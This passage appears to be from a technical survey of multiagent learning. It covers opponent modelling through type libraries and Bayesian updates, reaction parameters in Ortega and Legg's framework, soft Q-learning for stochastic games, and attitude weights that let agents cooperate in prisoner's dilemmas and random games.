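In *Unifying Convergence and No-regret in Multiagent Learning*, Banerjee and Peng argue that the existing taxonomy of opponents was incomplete because it lacked eventually stationary opponents, which may change their behaviour for a while but then settle down. MetaStrategy could mishandle such an opponent. If the opponent's action frequencies happened to be steady during the test and changed afterwards, the learner would keep responding to the old frequencies unless its average payoff fell below its security value.

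Banerjee and Peng's algorithm adapts to opponents without classifying them. It gradually shifts probability towards actions that do well against the others' current strategies. It makes larger adjustments to actions that it uses less often than its part of a known equilibrium prescribes, but this difference fades over time. Banerjee and Peng prove that the algorithm comes close to a best response against eventually stationary opponents. Against a copy of itself, it converges to an equilibrium in all games with two players and two actions each, and in some larger games.

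Against any other opponent, it guarantees no regret in the long run. Regret is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned than the learner did, against the other player's actual moves. This guarantee is at least as strong as safety, but it has a serious drawback in games like the prisoner's dilemma, as Powers and Shoham had pointed out for no-regret learning in general. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat, the learner has 300 points. Defecting against those 100 cooperative moves would have earned 400, so its regret is 1 point a round, even though tit-for-tat would never have kept cooperating with a defector. To avoid regret, the learner has to defect, and it ends up with 1 point a round instead of 3.

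Eventually stationary players are missing, and so are some finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Powers and Shoham note that these particular automata don't fit any limit on memory. One example is a three-state player that forgives the learner's first defection but defects forever after the second. If the first defection happened more than $k$ rounds ago, the last $k$ rounds don't show whether the player will forgive the next one, however large $k$ is. A continuous measure such as Ortega and Legg's reaction parameter avoids boundaries between classes, though it measures something else.

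### Beliefs over a library of types

Instead of testing for one broad class, the learner can keep a library of specific strategies, or types, and estimate how likely the other player is to be using each. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, analyse this method. The learner begins with a prior probability $P(\theta)$ for each type $\theta$. If the other player has chosen actions $b_1, \dots, b_t$, the updated belief is

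$$\Pr(\theta \mid b_1,\dots,b_t) = \frac{P(\theta)\,\prod_{\tau=1}^{t} \pi_\theta(b_\tau)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,\prod_{\tau=1}^{t} \pi_{\theta'}(b_\tau)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(b_\tau)$ is the probability that a player of type $\theta$ would have chosen $b_\tau$, given everything that had happened before. The learner then plans ahead, weighting each possible future by these beliefs. Because the plan takes into account how future moves would change the beliefs, the learner will run a test when the information is worth the cost.

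For example, suppose the library for the prisoner's dilemma contains only "always cooperate" and tit-for-tat, and the learner considers them equally likely. As long as the learner cooperates, both types cooperate with probability 1, so the belief stays at one half. A learner that always cooperates can never tell them apart. A single defection settles the matter in the next round:

| | Payoff against "always cooperate" | Payoff against tit-for-tat |
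|---|---|---|
| **Round 1: learner defects** | 4 | 4 |
| **Round 2: learner returns to cooperation** | 3 | 0 |
| **Later rounds** | 4 each, by defecting | 3 each, by cooperating |

Steady cooperation would have earned 3 points in every round. Against tit-for-tat, the test loses 2 points (4 + 0 instead of 3 + 3). Against the player that always cooperates, it gains 1 point in round 1 and in every round from the third onwards. If $p$ is the prior probability of "always cooperate" and the game has $n$ rounds left, the test is worth running when $p(n-1) > 2(1-p)$, ignoring the temptation to defect in the final round. At even odds, more than 3 rounds must remain. If only one player in a hundred always cooperates, more than 199 must remain.

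If the library also includes the grim strategy, a test defection against grim loses 2 points in every later round, while the gain against "always cooperate" is still only 1 point a round. In a long game, the test now raises the expected score only if "always cooperate" is more than twice as likely as grim.

Evidence builds up more slowly if the types behave randomly. Suppose tit-for-tat forgives one defection in three. If the learner defects and the other player still cooperates, the probability of "always cooperate" rises from 0.5 to 0.75. It reaches 0.9 after a second unpunished defection and 0.96 after a third.

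A learner can recognise its opponent's type very quickly when its library contains that type. Albrecht and colleagues tested a learner on 78 two-action games with a library of ten types, one of which was correct. The learner often identified the correct type after only three to five rounds, and in most cases in under 20. But its initial beliefs could still affect its payoffs long afterwards, because different beliefs led to different opening moves, which influenced how the other player behaved. A prior that favoured types likely to give the learner high payoffs tended to raise the learner's payoffs, while one that favoured types doing well for themselves tended to raise the other player's.

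If the player's type is fixed and every type in the library has a positive prior, the learner's predictions will eventually become accurate. It may still never identify the type. In one of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, a player cooperates if the learner has just cooperated, and otherwise starts defecting forever with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its type. Once the player starts defecting, the learner can predict every later move but can't be certain which probability was true.

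The update also fails if the player switches between types. Suppose the player sometimes uses a type that always plays A and sometimes one that always plays B. Once both actions have occurred, both types have probability zero and the formula divides by zero. Albrecht and colleagues propose adding the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them. This handles switching, but it can make mistakes when types overlap. If the player always picks A and the library also contains a type that tosses a coin between A and B, the additive update settles on a probability of only 2/3 for the correct type.

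Fast recognition matters most when the learner doesn't stay with one opponent for long. In *Towards a fast detection of opponents in repeated stochastic games*, Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers (2017) study a learner that plays short series of games against randomly drawn opponents and can see their actions but not their identities. Their algorithm computes policies for the stochastic game, updates a belief over the possible opponents during play, and uses that belief to select a policy. It detected opponents quickly and earned higher average rewards than Pepper, the best existing method for such games. In a companion paper, *Learning against sequential opponents in repeated stochastic games*, they argue that a learner in the real world is more likely to face the same situation with changing opponents than to keep meeting a fixed set of opponents.

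### When the true type is missing

The probabilities an agent assigns to the types in its library are relative. A probability of 99% for tit-for-tat means that tit-for-tat explains the opponent's moves much better than the other types do, but it may still explain them badly.

Suppose the library again contains "always cooperate" and tit-for-tat, each of which now makes the wrong move 1% of the time, but the other player is using grim. The learner defects once as a test. The other player defects in response, so the probability of tit-for-tat rises from 50% to 99%. The learner goes back to cooperating and expects cooperation in return, but grim keeps defecting. Each further defection has a probability of 1% under both types, so the belief stays at 99%. If the learner acts on this belief, it will keep cooperating and get 0 a round, although defecting would earn it 1.

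An incorrect library isn't always harmful. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, a player alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the learner has to match its choice once to complete a task. With a library containing "always right" and "left, right, right", the learner predicts only about half the moves but succeeds by the second round. If the library contains only "right, left", the learner picks the wrong side every time, because it has no other hypothesis to switch to. Albrecht and colleagues prove that a learner with the wrong types completes its task as quickly and reliably as one with the true types if both move between equivalent situations with the same probabilities. Software can check this condition, but only if somebody knows the true types.

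During play, the learner can instead test a type's plausibility without comparing it with other types. In Albrecht and colleagues' method, the learner generates many artificial sequences of moves from the suspected type, then scores how well these and the real moves fit that type. If the real moves fit much worse than the artificial ones usually do, it rejects the type. In the grim example, five unexpected defections in a row would have a probability of one in ten billion under tit-for-tat, so a suitable test would soon reject tit-for-tat. The learner could then try other types or fall back on its maximin strategy. Its library could also include a model that learns from the other player's real moves. If that model learns correctly, the learner's beliefs will eventually shift towards it.

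### Networks trained on mixed partners

A neural network can learn to recognise opponents' types without an explicit library of them. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small recurrent networks, which carry information from round to round, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player scored 1 point for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being exploited.

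Each network played half of its training games against another learning network and the other half against a randomly generated player. The generated player was defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. "Always cooperate" and tit-for-tat are special cases of this kind of player. The network had to infer its partner's kind from the moves alone.

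Weis and colleagues trained networks in two ways. One used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the other, the network learned to predict upcoming moves and rewards, simulated 15 rounds ahead, and favoured actions that led to higher simulated rewards. This second method started with 200,000 recorded games between random players and added 20,000 new games in each of 30 training phases. Under both methods, the learning networks came to cooperate with each other on average across ten runs.

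The networks ended up defecting instead of cooperating when they trained only with each other. They also ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues accurately identified the partner for them, either by giving them the random player's five probabilities at the start or by telling them that their partner was another learning network.

Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion. An extortionate player rewards cooperation just enough to make it the other player's best response, while keeping the larger share of the gains, much like the unequal deals that Manipulator can offer. They tested the explanation in three steps:

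1. They trained a network only against random players. It learned to identify its partner within a game and adapt to it.
2. They froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort it, and averaged about 0.9 points a round with the prediction-based method and 1.25 with the standard one.
3. They let two extortionate networks train against each other. Each one's pressure on the other to cooperate moved both towards cooperation.

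On this account, a network that must infer its partner's type adapts during the game, and its partner can exploit this adaptation. When both adapt, each can push the other towards cooperation. A network that already knows its partner's type does not need to adapt in this way, so this pressure to cooperate is missing.

The evidence for the third step is stronger with the prediction-based method than with the standard one, where some pairs of extortionate networks moved towards cooperation and later collapsed into mutual defection. The second step also shows that recognising a partner doesn't protect a learner. The frozen network could identify random players and respond well to them, but it had never played against an opponent that was trying to shape its responses.

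Earlier methods for influencing another learner had to either assume a particular learning rule for it or separate fast learners from slow ones that observe them. Weis and colleagues cite 2025 work that applies both approaches to language models. They argue that their own simpler method should also suit language models, because these models already adapt to what they see in context and train on varied data. Their experiments covered only small networks and this one game.

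## Attitude as strength of reaction to the learner's strategy

Ortega and Legg use a single scale, rather than separate classes, to describe every environment, whether it is another player, a slot machine or a source of data. The scale is the reaction parameter β, which is positive if the environment is friendly, negative if it is hostile and 0 if it ignores the learner.

The environment reacts to the learner's private strategy, meaning the probability that the learner will choose each action. The environment may know these probabilities from earlier games or from spying. It doesn't see the action itself, so a hostile player that knows the learner is about to toss a coin still can't tell how the coin will land.

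β doesn't have to describe a real opponent. Ortega and Legg suggest that a learner trained in a simulator could treat the real world as hostile, to guard against the simulator's errors.

### One objective for both players

The model covers a single round. The learner chooses an action $a$, the other player chooses $b$, and the learner's payoff is $U(a,b)$. Each player starts from a habit, the strategy it would follow if it knew nothing about the other. (Ortega and Legg call this the prior strategy.) The learner moves from its habit $\pi_0$ to a new strategy $\pi$, and the other player moves from $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma$. One objective governs both moves:

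$$J = \sum_{a,b} \pi(a)\,\sigma(b)\,U(a,b) \;-\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_b \sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma_0(b)}$$

The first term is the learner's expected payoff. The other two are penalties for leaving a habit. Each sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the new strategy equals the old one and grows as they move apart. The factors 1/α and 1/β scale these penalties. Here α is the learner's own reaction parameter, not the learning rate of earlier sections. When α is large, the learner can change its strategy with little penalty, and when α is close to 0, it has to keep its habit.

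The learner always maximises $J$. The other player also maximises it if β is positive, but minimises it if β is negative. When β is negative, −1/β is positive, so the other player's departures from habit raise $J$, which limits how far a hostile player will depart from habit. $J$ doesn't include the other player's own payoff.

To find the other player's best response, fix the learner's strategy and write $u(b) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,U(a,b)$ for the learner's average payoff when the other player chooses $b$. The probabilities $\sigma(b)$ have to add up to 1, which a Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of. Setting the derivative of $J$ with respect to $\sigma(b)$ to zero gives

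$$u(b) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma_0(b)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\sigma(b)$ produces an exponential, and the constraint fixes its scale:

$$\sigma(b) = \frac{\sigma_0(b)\,e^{\beta u(b)}}{\sum_{b'} \sigma_0(b')\,e^{\beta u(b')}}$$

The same formula gives a maximum when β is positive and a minimum when β is negative. The learner's best response has the same form, with $\pi_0$ in place of $\sigma_0$, α in place of β, and the average payoff of each of the learner's actions in the exponent.

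If one of the other player's actions is worth one point more to the learner than a second action, that player multiplies its habitual odds of choosing the first over the second by $e^\beta$. This factor is 2.72 for β = 1 and 0.37 for β = −1.

### The matching game at four values of β

The four slot machines that Ortega and Legg played by coin toss and by fixed schedule follow this formula. All four play the matching game and have the same habit, which is to choose left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6. They differ only in β.

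Take the friendly machine, with β = 1, and a learner that always picks left. The learner's payoff is 1 if the reward is on the left and 0 if it is on the right, so the machine chooses left with probability

$$\frac{0.4\,e^{1}}{0.4\,e^{1} + 0.6\,e^{0}} = \frac{1.087}{1.687} = 0.644$$

If the learner always picks right, the machine chooses right with probability 1.631/2.031 = 0.803. A learner that splits its pulls evenly but predictably between the two sides gets the average of these, 0.724. The same calculation for each machine gives:

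| β | Learner always picks left | Learner always picks right | Even, predictable split | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.803 | 0.724 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.197 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 0.083 | 0.169 | 0.126 | 0.500 |

When the learner flips a fair coin, both exponents in the formula are equal and cancel, so the machine keeps its habit and the learner earns 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. The learner's payoff differs between the coin and the schedule only because of what the machine can predict.

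### Friend and foe as the two ends of the scale

The friend and foe cases of friend-or-foe Q-learning arise when both players can react without limit. As α and the size of β grow, the two penalty terms vanish and only the expected payoff is left. If β is positive, both players maximise this payoff and its value is the largest entry in the payoff table, which is the friend formula. If β is negative, the learner maximises it and the other player minimises it, which is the foe formula. At β = 0, the other player keeps its habit and the learner chooses its best action against that habit.

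If β is finite and the learner can react without limit, $J$ in the matching game is within 0.92/|β| of either the friend value of 1 or the foe value of 0.5. That distance is the machine's largest possible penalty, log(1/0.4)/|β|, which it incurs by abandoning its habit and always choosing left. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) has a similar bound for zero-sum stochastic games. The argument requires the habit to give every action some chance, because an action with a habitual probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever β is.

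The middle of the scale matters because the best strategy there can differ from the one either label implies. Suppose the learner can react without limit and the machine is slightly hostile, with β = −0.2. Always picking right still earns 0.55, because the machine is biased towards the right and can't shift far from it. A learner that labels the machine a foe tosses a coin and gets 0.5. The advantage of always picking right disappears at β = −0.405, where the machine can just cancel its own bias (0.6 × $e^{-0.405}$ = 0.4). Beyond that point the learner has to mix. At β = −1 its equilibrium strategy is to pick left 30% of the time and right 70%, which moves the machine to even odds. As the hostility grows, the learner's mix approaches 50/50.

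Ortega and Legg conclude that a learner that can't tell such environments apart finely will play worse than it could, even against friendly ones.

### Equilibria and how to compute them

At least one equilibrium always exists with these best responses, because the two formulas together form a continuous map from the set of strategy pairs to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, such a map leaves some pair unchanged.

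Ortega and Legg also prove that in equilibrium the learner is indifferent between the actions it uses, because they all have the same net payoff. An action's net payoff is α times its expected payoff minus a penalty, the logarithm of $\pi(a)/\pi_0(a)$. The corresponding result holds for the other player. In an ordinary mixed equilibrium, the payoffs themselves have to be equal. Here a better action can keep its advantage, because choosing it still more often would add as much to the penalty as to the payoff. For example, when the learner always picks left and β = 1, the machine's net payoff is 0.52 for both actions, from 1 − 0.48 for left and 0 + 0.52 for right.

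A friendly game can have several equilibria, whereas a hostile one has only one. At β = 1, a learner that always picks left faces a machine that chooses left 64% of the time, so it has no reason to switch, even though it would get 0.80 if both switched to right. This is a milder form of the coordination problem that friend-learners had in the grid games.

To compute an equilibrium, Ortega and Legg avoid plain gradient steps on $J$, which they found numerically brittle, especially for α and β near 0. They update the logarithms of the probabilities instead:

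1. Start with each player at its habit.
2. Move the learner's log-probabilities a fraction η of the way towards those of its best response to the other player's current strategy.
3. Exponentiate them and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Do the same for the other player, using the learner's new strategy, and repeat.

The learning rate η can be a small constant or can shrink over time. In one run on the matching game, the learner's habit was to pick left 90% of the time and the other player's was to pick left 10% of the time, with α = 10 and β = −10. At the equilibrium for these settings, the learner picks left about 42% of the time and the other player about 37%.

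In *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) have since arrived at nearly the same update through work on zero-sum games. They call it magnetic mirror descent. Each step balances the payoff against staying close to both a fixed reference strategy and the current strategy. Solving for the new strategy gives the same weighted average of log-probabilities as in Ortega and Legg's second step. Sokota and colleagues proved that the method converges to its target at a geometric rate in two-player zero-sum games, including games with many moves.

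The target is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. *NashDreamer* (2026) uses the method to train agents for games with hidden information. It notes that a learner with a fixed reference strategy never quite reaches a Nash equilibrium, so a perfect opponent can always exploit the learner a little.

The equilibrium is also not quite the best a learner can do against an environment that really reacts, because each best-response formula treats the other strategy as given. At β = −1 in the matching game, the equilibrium mix of 30% left earns 0.50, but a learner that picks left 40% of the time and lets the machine respond earns 0.51. The gain is small here, but it has the same source as the gain from teaching an adaptive player in a repeated game.

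### High-variance arms and hostile labels

When a slot machine doesn't react to the learner's strategy, only the average rewards of its arms matter. Ortega and Legg's second experiment shows that variance also matters when the machine reacts. Their machine had four arms whose rewards roughly followed a bell curve. From one arm to the next, the average rose and the standard deviation fell in equal steps, from −0.2 to 0.2 and from 2 to 1 respectively, so the arm with the best average was also the most predictable. They kept α at 30 and varied β from −3 to 3.

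Near β = 0 the learner mostly pulled the arm with the best average. As the machine became friendlier, the learner settled on a single arm, but the choice moved to arms with a higher variance and a lower average. A machine can shift a wide distribution more cheaply than a narrow one. Moving the average of a normal distribution by $\delta$ costs $\delta^2/2s^2$, where $s$ is the standard deviation, so a shift of one point costs 0.125 for the widest arm and 0.5 for the narrowest. If the learner commits to one arm and β = 1, the machine raises the widest arm's average by 4 points and the narrowest arm's by 1, which easily outweighs the initial difference of 0.4. (Ortega and Legg cut off the extremes of the distributions, so their shifts would have been smaller.)

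Hostile machines forced the learner to mix arms, because they lower each arm's average in proportion to how often the learner pulls it, and they lower high-variance arms the most. For normal distributions without the cut-off, a learner with unlimited α facing β = −2 would pull the lowest-variance arm 52% of the time and the others 26%, 14% and 8%, in order of increasing variance.

In the third experiment, the learner classified data points whose labels the environment chose. The data were 25 points on a five-by-five grid, and each classifier divided them into two classes with a straight line. Weights and offsets could each take 25 values, which gave 625 possible classifiers. The learner chose a probability distribution over these classifiers, and the environment chose labels indirectly, through a distribution over the same set. The payoff was the number of points the learner classified correctly.

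Ortega and Legg first let the learner adapt to an indifferent environment, which made its boundary sharper. They then froze the learner and made the environment hostile, as in an attack on a trained classifier. At β = −0.1, the environment moved members of one class towards the learner's decision boundary, where errors were easiest to cause. At β = −1, it flipped the labels, causing nearly the largest possible error. When the learner could react again, with α = 10, it randomised its classifier slightly and did much better, because the environment could no longer flip every label reliably. With a friendly environment (β = 1), both sides settled on a sharp boundary and agreed on nearly every label.

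### What one number can't express

A β of −1 made one slot machine moderately hostile and the classifier's environment almost as hostile as possible, because payoffs reach 1 in the matching game and 25 in the classification task. The best-response formula always multiplies β by a payoff, so if rewards are counted in cents instead of dollars, β must be one hundred times smaller to produce the same behaviour. Values of β from different games are therefore comparable only if the payoffs are on the same scale.

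The same property means that β combines the will to harm with the ability to harm. Ortega and Legg's interpretation is mostly about ability. If the players' strategies depend on some background information, the average penalty for leaving a habit is the amount of information the player uses, and the size of β controls that amount. But a half-hearted enemy with excellent information and a determined one with poor information can have the same β. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) gives the general rule that two decision-makers with different parameters behave identically if the differences between their payoffs are inversely proportional to those parameters. The rule also holds when the parameters have opposite signs, so a player that helps under one payoff table behaves just like a player that harms under the same table with its signs reversed.

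Failing to distinguish a weak enemy from an indifferent player may not matter to a learner that only needs to choose its next move, since it needs to know what the other player will do but not why. The distinction matters when circumstances change. For example, better information makes a weak enemy dangerous but leaves an indifferent player harmless.

The model also cannot represent reciprocity, which is a more serious problem for cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player's cooperation raises the learner's payoff by 3 points whether the learner cooperates (3 instead of 0) or defects (4 instead of 1). The formula depends only on that difference, so for any β the other player treats a cooperator and a defector alike. No value of β describes a player that knows the learner's strategy and cooperates only with cooperators. Its reaction is friendly to cooperators and hostile to defectors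 because it is pursuing its own interest, which the objective leaves out.

The learner also has to know the other player's habit. If a machine chooses left 64% of the time against a learner that always picks left, it could be a friendly machine (β = 1) that habitually chooses left 40% of the time, or an indifferent one with a habit of 64%. Ortega and Legg outline how a learner could infer both the habit and β from repeated play. *Reactive bandits with attitude* (Ortega, Kim and Lee, 2015) had already described slot machines whose attitude varies continuously.

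The model covers a single round with no later consequences, so it does not describe repeated play. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* represents sequences as a decision tree in which each branching point has its own parameter, so the environment can help at one point, act randomly at the next and do harm at a third. But a tree of every possible history soon becomes too large to use.

### Soft Q-learning for stochastic games

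Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar (2018), in *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning*, apply the same objective to stochastic games. They wanted computer opponents of adjustable strength, because people lose interest in a game they can't win. Their learner updates its joint-action Q-values as in friend-or-foe Q-learning, but computes the value of the next state in two steps:

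$$Q_\beta(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_b \sigma_0(b)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a,b)}, \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\alpha Q_\beta(s,a)}$$

The first step averages over the other player's actions, favouring high values if β is positive and low values if it is negative. The second does the same over the learner's own actions. Neither step needs a linear programme. The update is a contraction for any finite, non-zero α and β, so the values converge as they do in friend-or-foe Q-learning.

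The shortcut can give the wrong value when the other player is hostile. Its first step calculates a separate reply to each of the learner's actions, as if the other player could see the action before responding. In the matching game with unlimited reactions, a hostile player would then always avoid the learner's pick, making the state worth 0 a round. The correct foe value is 0.5, because a real opponent can't see the result of the learner's coin flip before choosing. If the other player moves first instead, the same reasoning gives 1. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that their game has a single value regardless of which player optimises first. The proof applies to players who choose strategies without seeing each other's actions, and the closed formulas don't compute that value. The formulas suit games in which the other player moves second, and with unlimited reactions they also give the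 correct friend value.

In experiments, the scale worked as intended. On a five-by-six grid, the learner lost 0.02 points for each move and gained 1 for picking up an object, and the two agents could block each other. Grau-Moya and colleagues fixed α at 20 and varied β from −20 to 20. The learner scored high when the other agent was helpful or only weakly hostile, and low when it was strongly hostile. In the video game Pong, they replaced the table with a neural network that estimated values for 81 joint actions. The learner lost on average to an opponent with β = −50 and won against weaker ones. In a further test, the learner estimated β as it played and set its own α to match the size of the estimate, which brought its average score to about 0, an even game.

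Soft Q-learning therefore removes the restriction to a single round. The other two limits remain. β still combines will and ability, and Grau-Moya and colleagues assume that the other player's habit is to choose every action equally often.

Guan, Zhang and Tsiotras (2020), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation*, bring soft Q-learning closer to equilibrium play. Their learner solves minimax-Q's linear programme only occasionally and uses the solution as both players' habit. It then reduces α and β towards 0, so the players stick ever more closely to that habit. The method converges to a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions and was much faster than existing algorithms. It covers only zero-sum games, and its habits are a computational device rather than a description of how any real opponent behaves.

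### Observed habits and separate payoffs

A learner can estimate the other player's habit by watching that player's actions. *A Regularized Opponent Model with Maximum Entropy Objective* (Tian, Wen and colleagues, 2019) does this for cooperative games. Its learner models the partner that would best suit its own plans, but the model is penalized for departing from the frequencies of the partner's past actions. Without the penalty, the learner would plan for an ideal partner, although the real one has no access to the plan and may be learning something else. Friend-Q has no such penalty, which is why its learners collided on the grid. In a repeated matrix game and a game with continuous actions, Tian and colleagues' learners did better than strong alternatives.

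Their solution covers only the friendly half of the scale, with a fixed penalty equivalent to β = 1. The convergence proof requires a symmetric game with a single best outcome, so it does not cover the common-interest matching game. Past frequencies are also an imperfect measure of the partner's habit, because they already include any reactions to the learner.

Another player's will and ability are easier to separate if its goals are clear from the payoffs. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) presents Albatross, a learner with a parameter that represents only how rationally the other player acts, with random play as the lowest value. Albatross estimates this parameter during a game, cooperates with a rational partner and relies on itself if the partner doesn't cooperate. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality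 Curricula* (2023) uses a similar parameter to control the strength of an adversary during training, but there the adversary is known to be hostile.

In Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, each player has its own payoffs and its own degree of caution, and prepares for an imaginary adversary that is penalized for departing from the other players' actual strategies. This is close to Ortega and Legg's hostile case, with the actual strategies in place of the habit. Suppose the other player in the matching game picks left 80% of the time. Always picking left earns 0.80 on average, but a cautious learner whose imaginary adversary has β = −1 values it at −log(0.8$e^{-1}$ + 0.2) = 0.70. Without the penalty, the adversary would reduce that value to 0.

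A second parameter sets how precisely each player optimises. Mazumdar and colleagues show that, for suitable combinations of the caution and precision parameters, players can compute an equilibrium efficiently in any game with finitely many players, actions and rounds. Combinations in this range also reproduced people's average play in 13 two-player games to within 1%. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) extends the idea to two-player games without a final round. Its Q-learning rule converges for any payoffs if the two parameters are suitable and the discount factor isn't too high.

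These models drop the assumptions that the other player follows a fixed habit and cares only about the learner's payoff. But they no longer measure the other player's attitude, because the learner assumes hostility as a precaution and can be just as cautious towards a friend as towards a foe.

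## Attitude as the weight placed on another's payoff

Ortega and Legg's reaction parameter describes how another player treats the learner but leaves out what that player wants for itself. Another way to grade attitude includes both payoffs. Each player acts as if its payoff were

$$\text{its own payoff} + w \times \text{the other player's payoff}$$

A player's attitude towards the other player is the weight $w$ it places on that player's payoff. The weight affects only what the first player chooses, and the points still come from the original game.

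A player with $w = 1$ values the other's points as highly as its own. Two such players both want the largest total, so any game between them is one of common interest. A player with $w = 0$ is self-interested. A player with $w = -1$ cares only about its lead over the other player, and two such players are pure rivals, whatever the original payoffs. Intermediate weights set the rate at which a player trades its own points against the other's. At $w = 0.5$, for example, a player will give up 1 point if the other gains more than 2.

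Counting every payoff in cents instead of dollars changes the reaction parameter but not $w$. But using $w$ means assuming that one player's points are comparable with the other's.

### Cooperation from partial concern

In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, cooperating always costs a player 1 point (3 instead of 4, or 0 instead of 1) and always gives the other player 3 more. Cooperation is therefore the better move, whatever the other does, once $3w > 1$, or $w > 1/3$. With $w = 0.5$, the other player sees these payoffs:

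| | Learner cooperates | Learner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Other player cooperates** | 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| **Other player defects** | 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 4 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |

Two players like this get 3 points each instead of 1, although each still cares twice as much about itself as about the other.

A player that gives some weight to the learner's payoff won't always help the learner. Littman's friend cooperates with a defecting learner because it ignores its own payoff, which would take an infinite $w$. The player with $w = 0.5$ also cooperates with a defector, but only because it gives up little by doing so. If it had to lose 2 points to give the learner 3, it would refuse.

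A fixed weight can't represent reciprocity either. Cooperating always means giving up 1 point so that the other player gains 3, so this player keeps cooperating with a learner that defects forever, and gets 0 points each round. To reciprocate, a player has to adjust its weight to the other's behaviour, which requires an estimate of the other's weight.

One move reveals little about that weight. Defection in this dilemma shows only that $w$ is at most 1/3, so a player at 0.3 looks the same as one at −1. Damer and Gini (2008), in *A Minimally Constrained Environment for the Study of Cooperation*, give a version in which exploiting a cooperator pays 5 instead of 4. They put the threshold for cooperating at 0.66 and conclude that a learner couldn't tell a player at 0.5 from a hostile one. Both claims hold only if the player expects the learner to cooperate. If it expects defection, the threshold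 is 1/4, because cooperating is then worth $5w$ and defecting $1 + w$. A player at 0.5 would therefore defect only if it expected the learner to cooperate.

Some games reveal even less about the weight. In the opposed matching game, the other player's weighted payoff is 1 minus $(1-w)$ times the learner's payoff, so with any weight below 1, that player wants the learner to score as little as possible. In the common-interest version, the other player wants a match with any weight above −1.

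### Tracking attitude through a stream of random games

Damer and Gini study two agents that meet repeatedly but never play the same game twice. In each game, both players have 16 actions, with random payoffs between 0 and 1 that both can see. No action is labeled "cooperate", so an agent can't use tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last choice to cooperate or defect. Asking the other player for its attitude doesn't help, because a self-interested player gains by claiming to be generous.

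In *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, Damer and Gini describe a learner that works as follows:

1. It starts with 400 guesses about the other player, all equally credible. Each guess has three parts: the other's attitude, the attitude that the other attributes to the learner, and the equilibrium that the other picks when a game has several. The guessed attitudes follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
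2. When a new game arrives, it recalculates both players' payoffs under each guess and finds an equilibrium of the resulting game. This gives a probability for each of the other player's actions.
3. It sets its own attitude to its estimate of the other's plus 0.1, but never below 0 or above 1. It then plays its part of the equilibrium for those attitudes.
4. It sees what the other player did and multiplies each guess's credibility by the probability which that guess gave to the action.
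5. If a few guesses come to dominate, it draws 400 new ones, favouring the credible ones and adding some random variation. The trigger is an effective number of guesses, $1/\sum c_i^2$, below 200, where $c_i$ is the share of credibility held by guess $i$.

Damer and Gini set the lower limit at 0 because revenge would reduce the learner's own score. The upper limit prevents a contest in which each player tries to make the other accept the larger payoff.

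In these games, players get most of the benefit of cooperation by placing only a small weight on each other's payoffs. Damer and Gini (2010) report in *Learning to Cooperate in Normal Form Games* that two players with known attitudes of 0 average 0.80 each, compared with 0.87 when both attitudes are 0.2 and 0.90 when both are 1.

The number of games the learner needed depended on the opponent:

- **Fixed attitude:** the learner came close to the best possible payoff after 10 to 20 games. In this test it played a best response to its predictions and didn't reciprocate.
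- **A copy of the learner:** two reciprocating copies took about 30 games to reach roughly the payoff of two fully cooperative players. Damer and Gini (2011), in *Friend or Foe?*, report that each copy could predict the other's moves accurately after 15 to 20.
- **Drifting attitude:** when the other player's attitude and beliefs shifted slightly after every game, payoffs stayed high. Even with a standard deviation of 0.5 per game, the learner's predictions were as good as identifying the right action out of 16 55% of the time.
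- **Sudden changes:** when the other player occasionally drew a completely new attitude, the learner could keep up only if the chance of this was at most 5% per game. At 25%, it had about four games to learn each new attitude, which wasn't enough.

These numbers are far smaller than the 300,000 rounds in M-Qubed's matches, but M-Qubed isn't given the other player's payoffs. Damer and Gini's learner also relies on the other player choosing equilibrium strategies. Their 2008 simulations typically had about eight equilibria per game, and cooperation became impossible when each player picked one at random.

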